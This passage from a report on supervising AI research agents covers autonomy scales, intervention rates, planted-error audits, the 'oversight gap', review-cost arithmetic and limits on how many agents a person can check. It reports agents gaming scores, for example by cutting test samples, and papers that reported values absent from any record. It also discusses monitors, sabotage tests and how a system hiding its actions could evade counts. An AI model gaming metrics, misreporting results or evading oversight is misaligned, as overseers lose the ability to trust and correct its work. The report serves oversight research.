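| 3 | Links several stages | Consultant | Collaborator | Collaborates |
| 4 | Uses its results to choose the next step | Approver | Research associate | Leads |
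| 5 | Open-ended research | Observer | Not used | Works alone |

A system's level is hard to interpret unless the scale is named, because scales number and name their levels differently. Sakana AI's The AI Scientist is at level 4 on Ding and colleagues' scale and at level 5 on the scale of user roles. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets several scales side by side, and the word "consultant" has different meanings in two of them. In one, the consultant at level 2 is an AI that answers questions. In the other, the consultant at level 3 is the user, whom the agent consults while it does the work.

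People also find it hard to agree on a system's level within one scale. In Ding and colleagues' survey, a second coder checked ten of the systems and agreed with the first on the autonomy level of only five. Reading only the abstracts may explain part of the disagreement. With only ten systems, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter to three quarters. Ding and colleagues therefore treat the levels as coarse labels. Epoch AI also calls its ratings subjective and wants people to redo them as AI improves.

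Even when everyone agrees on a system's level, that level does not measure how good the checks are. Nine systems in the survey reached level 4, where results feed into the next step. In seven of them, the feedback was an internal signal such as a benchmark score. Only CAMEO, a materials-research platform older than language-model agents, used a physical measurement to choose each new experiment. CAMEO needs very different supervision from the other systems at level 4.

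The scales do not measure whether people understand the work either. Anthropic used Epoch AI's scale to measure how much of its research and development work Claude led. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that "leads" requires a person to supervise the work and approve the result, but not to understand it.

### Intervention rates and later errors

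An intervention rate depends on how closely people watch an agent as well as on how much help it needs, so the rate will be zero if nobody reads the log. OpenAI's figure, for example, is more than half for successful tasks of four to eight hours. Bodkin and colleagues add that the rate does not distinguish a researcher who understood the code from one who only reacted when something failed. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said at what value its figures would lead it to restrict its agents.

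Anthropic's data on its coding agent, Claude Code, are similarly ambiguous. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve all the agent's actions automatically in about 20% of sessions. Experienced users give it more freedom but do not intervene much more often. They may have learned when to step in or may be paying less attention.

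Instructions can also change how often an agent asks for help. *AI Agents in Scientific Teams Should Be Studied as Human-Agent Systems* (Emami, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports the test on ten research tasks mentioned earlier. The agent asked the user only one question when it was encouraged to ask, and 92 when it was required to ask before every action. Its average score was 0.39 without the tool for asking questions and fell to 0.24 when it had to ask before every action. The replies were all an automatic message to continue, so the agent spent effort on questions and learned nothing from the answers. Neither count measures how much help the tasks required.

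Low intervention rates on short tasks may not carry over to long ones. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) studied 17 developers, 12 of them at one company, who mostly gave their agents small tasks. Watching the agent live was optional because reviewing the result afterwards was easy.

Errors found after work is accepted are closer to what supervision is meant to prevent. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The share of code changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share of changes that only undid an earlier change fell slightly, so reducing human review did no visible harm.

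Developers undo a change only if they notice the problem and think removal is the best repair, so a count of undone changes misses errors that were fixed by a later change or never found. Research errors are harder to notice because a wrong conclusion does not make a program crash. If reviewers look less carefully, they may find fewer errors even as the actual number rises.

### Planted errors and missing gates

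Planting errors, as Queen and colleagues did to test their audit agent, measures how many a reviewer catches. The result applies only to errors like the planted ones, and real mistakes may be subtler. The test also doesn't measure how often the agent under review makes mistakes. Small tests are imprecise, since a reviewer who catches 8 of 10 planted errors could have a true catch rate from about 49% to 94%.

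Running a trial without a gate shows whether that gate improves the final result. In the ten-topic trial by Liu and colleagues, the agent produced two acceptable papers with no human input, five with three gates, seven with input at six chosen decisions and five with approval at every stage. The difference between two and five papers could easily be due to chance. The benefit per intervention is also unclear, because the paper reports 6 interventions for the best regime in its table and 19 in its text. *Agon* (2026) points out that the human input was scripted, so the trial did not test supervision by a person who reads the work and responds to it.

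Average scores can hide which runs a gate helps. *PaperClaw* (2026) scored one paper by an autonomous agent and one by the same system with human steering, and both received 7.0. An autonomous draft that stalled before producing any results scored 3.0. *PaperClaw* concludes that steering mainly helps the weakest runs, which is plausible, but the steered and autonomous papers were on different topics.

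The choice of judge also matters. *Agon* cites a comparison in which AI reviewers gave three machine-written manuscripts an average score of 7.73, while human experts gave them 6.01. An AI judge might therefore find little benefit in a human checkpoint that an expert would value.

Liu and colleagues also removed an automatic gate that compares the numbers in a paper with the agent's recorded measurements. The number of acceptable papers rose from three to five out of ten, which alone would have made the gate look harmful, but three of those five contained values that appeared in no record.

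Even with that gate in place, one paper reported exactly zero bias for all eight statistical methods it compared. The zeros were real measurements from a broken experiment, so they passed the gate.

### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking the oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight a research process needs and how much it receives. Oversight here means understanding the process and using that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing an agent's output for errors. The paper distinguishes the oversight an organisation achieves from its capacity for oversight, meaning the expertise, time and tools available. A company with plenty of capable reviewers may still skip reviews to save time.

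Automation can widen or narrow the gap. Agents leave more detailed records than people do and free researchers to do more checking, and better agents may make fewer mistakes. But agents also produce more work to check and can erode the skills that checking requires.

Chan and colleagues suggest 14 metrics for AI companies. The table shows the ones most relevant to supervision.

| Metric | What it helps to measure | Main weakness |
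|---|---|---|
| Share of sabotage that reviewers and monitoring tools catch when researchers tell an AI to sabotage a test project | Capacity | A test project may be unrealistic, and the AI might never do this unprompted |
| Time that researchers spend on reviewing AI output | Oversight achieved | Time is a poor measure of attention |
| Defects in AI output, grouped by how people reviewed it | Oversight achieved and needed | People disagree about what a defect is, and many appear late |
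| Survey of AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Oversight achieved and needed | Staff may understate it |
| Real attempts by AI to subvert the research | Oversight needed | A system that hides its actions well will lower the count |
| List of actions that AI may take without approval | Oversight needed | Practice may differ from the written rules |

These metrics have no common unit, so subtracting one from another doesn't give the size of the gap. They are better for showing whether the gap is growing. If a company finds more defects in work that received the same review as before, it probably needs more oversight. Chan and colleagues also warn that many of the metrics detect a problem only after it has developed.

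Bodkin and colleagues object that such metrics do not establish when a company should stop. They propose comprehension audits, in which independent auditors choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A failure pauses any release that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem, and after repeated failures the whole unit loses its permission to release.

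This test is stricter than counting reviews, and a small research group could adapt it by asking whoever will sign the paper to explain the main analysis. It cannot replace checking the result, because a team may understand its analysis well and still be wrong.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that a result contains an error and c the chance that a review catches the error if there is one. Let L be the loss if the error gets through and r the cost of the review, both in the same unit. On average, the review pays for itself when

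```
p × c × L > r
```

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a laboratory is about to spend 40 hours on an experiment that makes sense only if a statement in an agent's report is true. The statement has a 20% chance of being wrong, and a one-hour review would catch the mistake half the time. The review would save an average of 0.2 × 0.5 × 40 = 4 hours, so it is clearly worthwhile. If only 2% of such statements were wrong, it would save an average of 0.4 hours, which is less than the hour it takes.

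The rule leaves out false alarms. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 10% of true statements and each rejection takes five hours to sort out, that adds 0.8 × 0.1 × 5 = 0.4 hours to the time the review takes.

A second review saves less time than the first. If we ignore false alarms, about 11% of the statements that pass the first review are still wrong. A second reviewer who is equally good and makes independent mistakes would save about 2.2 hours, but one who makes the same mistakes as the first would save almost nothing.

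The rule also relies on averages, so it is a bad guide when a single loss would be ruinous or nobody can estimate it. An agent that could publish patients' records should need approval every time, however reliable it has been.

Random checks of finished work give an estimate of p, the share of planted errors that reviewers catch gives c, and timing the reviews gives r. L is a judgement about what people will do with the result. The same statement may need no review in an internal note but a week's review before a clinical trial.

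### What a sample can show

An estimate of p can be imprecise. The Kosmos audit found 81 of 102 statements (79%) correct, but the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 71% to 86%. When an error would be serious, it is safer to use the pessimistic end of that interval and assume that 29% of statements are wrong.

An accuracy of 79.4% on single statements can still produce very unreliable reports. If errors are independent, a report of 20 statements has about a 1% chance of being entirely correct (0.794²⁰). Real errors tend to cluster, since one bad analysis can spoil several statements, so the share of error-free reports is probably higher. Either way, about four in every 20 statements are wrong on average.

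The error rate may be substantial even when random checks find no errors. If the true error rate is e, the chance that n random checks all come back clean is (1 − e)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when e is about 3/n, so n clean checks bound the error rate at roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. Thirty clean checks show only that the rate is below about 10%, and showing that it is below 1% takes about 300. If the reviewer catches only half of all errors, the bound doubles to 6/n.

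Bodkin and colleagues use the same arithmetic to work out how many random audits would find at least one failure.

| True failure rate | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

A small audit programme will detect widespread failure quickly but may miss an occasional failure for a long time. Auditors find rare failures sooner by choosing work that looks suspicious, such as a large change that someone approved within minutes. The error rate in that sample will be higher than the overall rate, so they should also pick some work at random.

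### Three jobs

The table applies the cost rule to three jobs. All the values are illustrative, with losses and costs in hours.

| Job | What a person could review | p | c | L | r | p × c × L | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof of a library statement | The statement, once a proof exists | 0.20 | 0.8 | 40 | 1 | 6.4 | Yes |
| | Every line of a proof that has passed comparator | 0.001 | 0.5 | 40 | 100 | 0.02 | No |
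| Tuning against a fixed metric | Each of 100 experiments | 0.01 | 0.8 | 20 | 0.25 | 0.16 | No |
| | The winning experiment | 0.63 | 0.8 | 20 | 1 | 10.1 | Yes |
| Open-ended study | The study design, before the agent builds on it | 0.35 | 0.5 | 30 | 1 | 5.3 | Yes |
| | Each main conclusion | 0.40 | 0.6 | 40 | 3 | 9.6 | Yes |
| | Each supporting statement | 0.15 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.12 | No |

A prover working on a formal statement from a library needs no supervision during the search beyond a sandbox and a budget, because comparator will check the proof. The remaining risk is that the statement differs from the intended problem. An audit of the Formal Conjectures library found that three statements in 100 were weaker than the original problem, and the share among proved statements can be higher because weaker statements are easier to prove. For example, if a prover succeeded on all three of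 them and on 12 of the other 97, a fifth of its proofs would be of a statement weaker than intended. An expert should therefore reread the statement after a proof arrives, especially if the proof is short.

An agent tuning against a fixed metric can run experiments without approval, since a failed experiment uses only computing time. The risk comes from picking the best score. Suppose each experiment has a 1% chance of exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and that doing so always produces the top score. Among 100 experiments, the chance that the winner exploited the flaw is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Checking the winner takes an hour, while checking every experiment for 15 minutes would take 25 hours.

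The person who checks the winner should run it on withheld data, compare the scoring code with the original and read the agent's notes. Zimmer and colleagues saw an agent reduce the number of test samples to "speed up evaluation", which also improved its result. *Infinity Machine* (2026) records four cases in which agents gamed a score, and in two of them the agents had described the trick in their reports before the operator noticed it. The notes did not help in the other two cases, so reading them cannot replace testing on withheld data.

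**An open-ended study.** People have to review an open-ended study before it is finished. The table's 35% risk of a bad design comes from the trial of HLER, the social science system. A bad design wastes all the agent's later work, so a gate at the design stage is worthwhile even if the reviewer misses half of the bad designs.

At the end, each main conclusion deserves a careful check, because the Kosmos audit found that statements interpreting several results were wrong far more often than other statements. The supporting statements are not worth checking one by one, but checking a random sample will show whether the report is unusually bad. If a main conclusion depends on a supporting statement, that statement's L is much higher than one hour, and someone should check it too.

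### How many agents one person can supervise

The cost rule treats each review separately, but reviewers have a limited number of hours. If a person can do H hours of careful review a day, and each agent returns m results a day that take r hours each to review, that person can supervise

```
N = H / (m × r)
```

agents. With four hours a day, three results per agent and half an hour per result, the limit is 2.7, so in practice two agents.

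Suppose one result in five is wrong and a careful review catches 60% of the errors. With two agents, the reviewer reads all six results a day, and about 0.5 errors a day get through. With ten agents, there are 30 results a day and the reviewer has time for only eight, so about five errors get through. That is ten times as many errors with only five times as many agents. Skimming all 30 might not help, because reviewers catch a smaller share of errors when they read faster.

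Companies are already reaching this limit. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. At the company described in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, output doubled while the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month. The company kept pace by having work bypass human reviewers instead of having them review faster.

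*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls it "oversight saturation" when agents produce more than people can check, and warns that it can go unnoticed for a long time before it causes a failure. A growing queue of unread results is a visible sign, but saturation is harder to spot when the queue stays short because people approve everything quickly. Managers should therefore also compare the time spent on each review with the time a careful review takes.

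Teams can raise the limit by making each result quicker to check. *When Review Alone No Longer Scales* (2026) describes software teams that review plans and diagrams of a system's structure instead of every line of code. One team also has separate agents propose plans, which help show when the working agent has drifted. Reviewing plans and diagrams makes large changes easier to judge, but the code can be faulty even when the plan is correct.

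A reviewer can also supervise more agents if each returns fewer, larger results. Zimmer and colleagues ran an agent for over 20 hours without intervention, much of it spent waiting for training runs. If each agent returned one result a day that took an hour to review, the same reviewer could supervise four. There is less room for this in open-ended work, because the agent may build a whole day's work on a bad early decision.

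People may misjudge how many agents they can supervise. *ParallelPilot* (2026), a study of a tool for running several coding agents at once, recorded the largest number each participant ran and the number they felt comfortable supervising. But someone may feel comfortable with eight agents because they have stopped reading closely. Planting a few errors while the person supervises different numbers of agents, and counting how many they catch, would be a better test.

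### When to loosen, when to tighten

People can loosen supervision of one kind of task once random checks show that its error rate is below what they can tolerate. If they can accept 5%, they need about 60 checks in a row without finding an error. One error in 60 raises the upper bound on the error rate to about 8%, and getting back to 5% would take around 95 checks in total, with no further errors. They also need evidence that the reviewer would have caught an error, and planting some in the same batch helps provide it.

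A team that loosens supervision should still check a smaller random sample, because otherwise it cannot tell when the error rate rises. Loosening one gate at a time is also safer. The reviewer at that gate can first let the agent proceed and record what they would have changed. If they find nothing worth changing over a few dozen runs, the gate probably isn't needed for that kind of task.

Some events justify tightening supervision immediately:

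- A random check finds a serious error, or a reviewer misses a planted one.
- An agent takes an action outside its permissions, even a harmless one.
- Scores jump without an explanation that somebody can confirm.
- Reviewers fall behind, or approve everything.
- The results start to feed into something with a larger L, such as a publication or a treatment.

A sample is evidence only about the system that produced it. Changing the model or the software around it may reduce errors, but it may also introduce different ones that the existing checks were not designed to catch. Both p and c can therefore change, so the old estimates are not safe to reuse.

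A better model can also make a team's existing checks wasteful. Once errors are rare, reviewers may spend most of their review time on false alarms, as in the earlier example of an AI judge for Lean translations.

Before switching to a new model, a team can test it on a private set of finished tasks whose correct results the team knows, and have reviewers check its output with new errors planted in it. When the new model goes into use, the team can return to the tighter supervision it used at first and do a new set of random checks. Sixty checks at half an hour each take 30 hours, so a team in the middle of a project may reasonably keep the old model until the project is finished.
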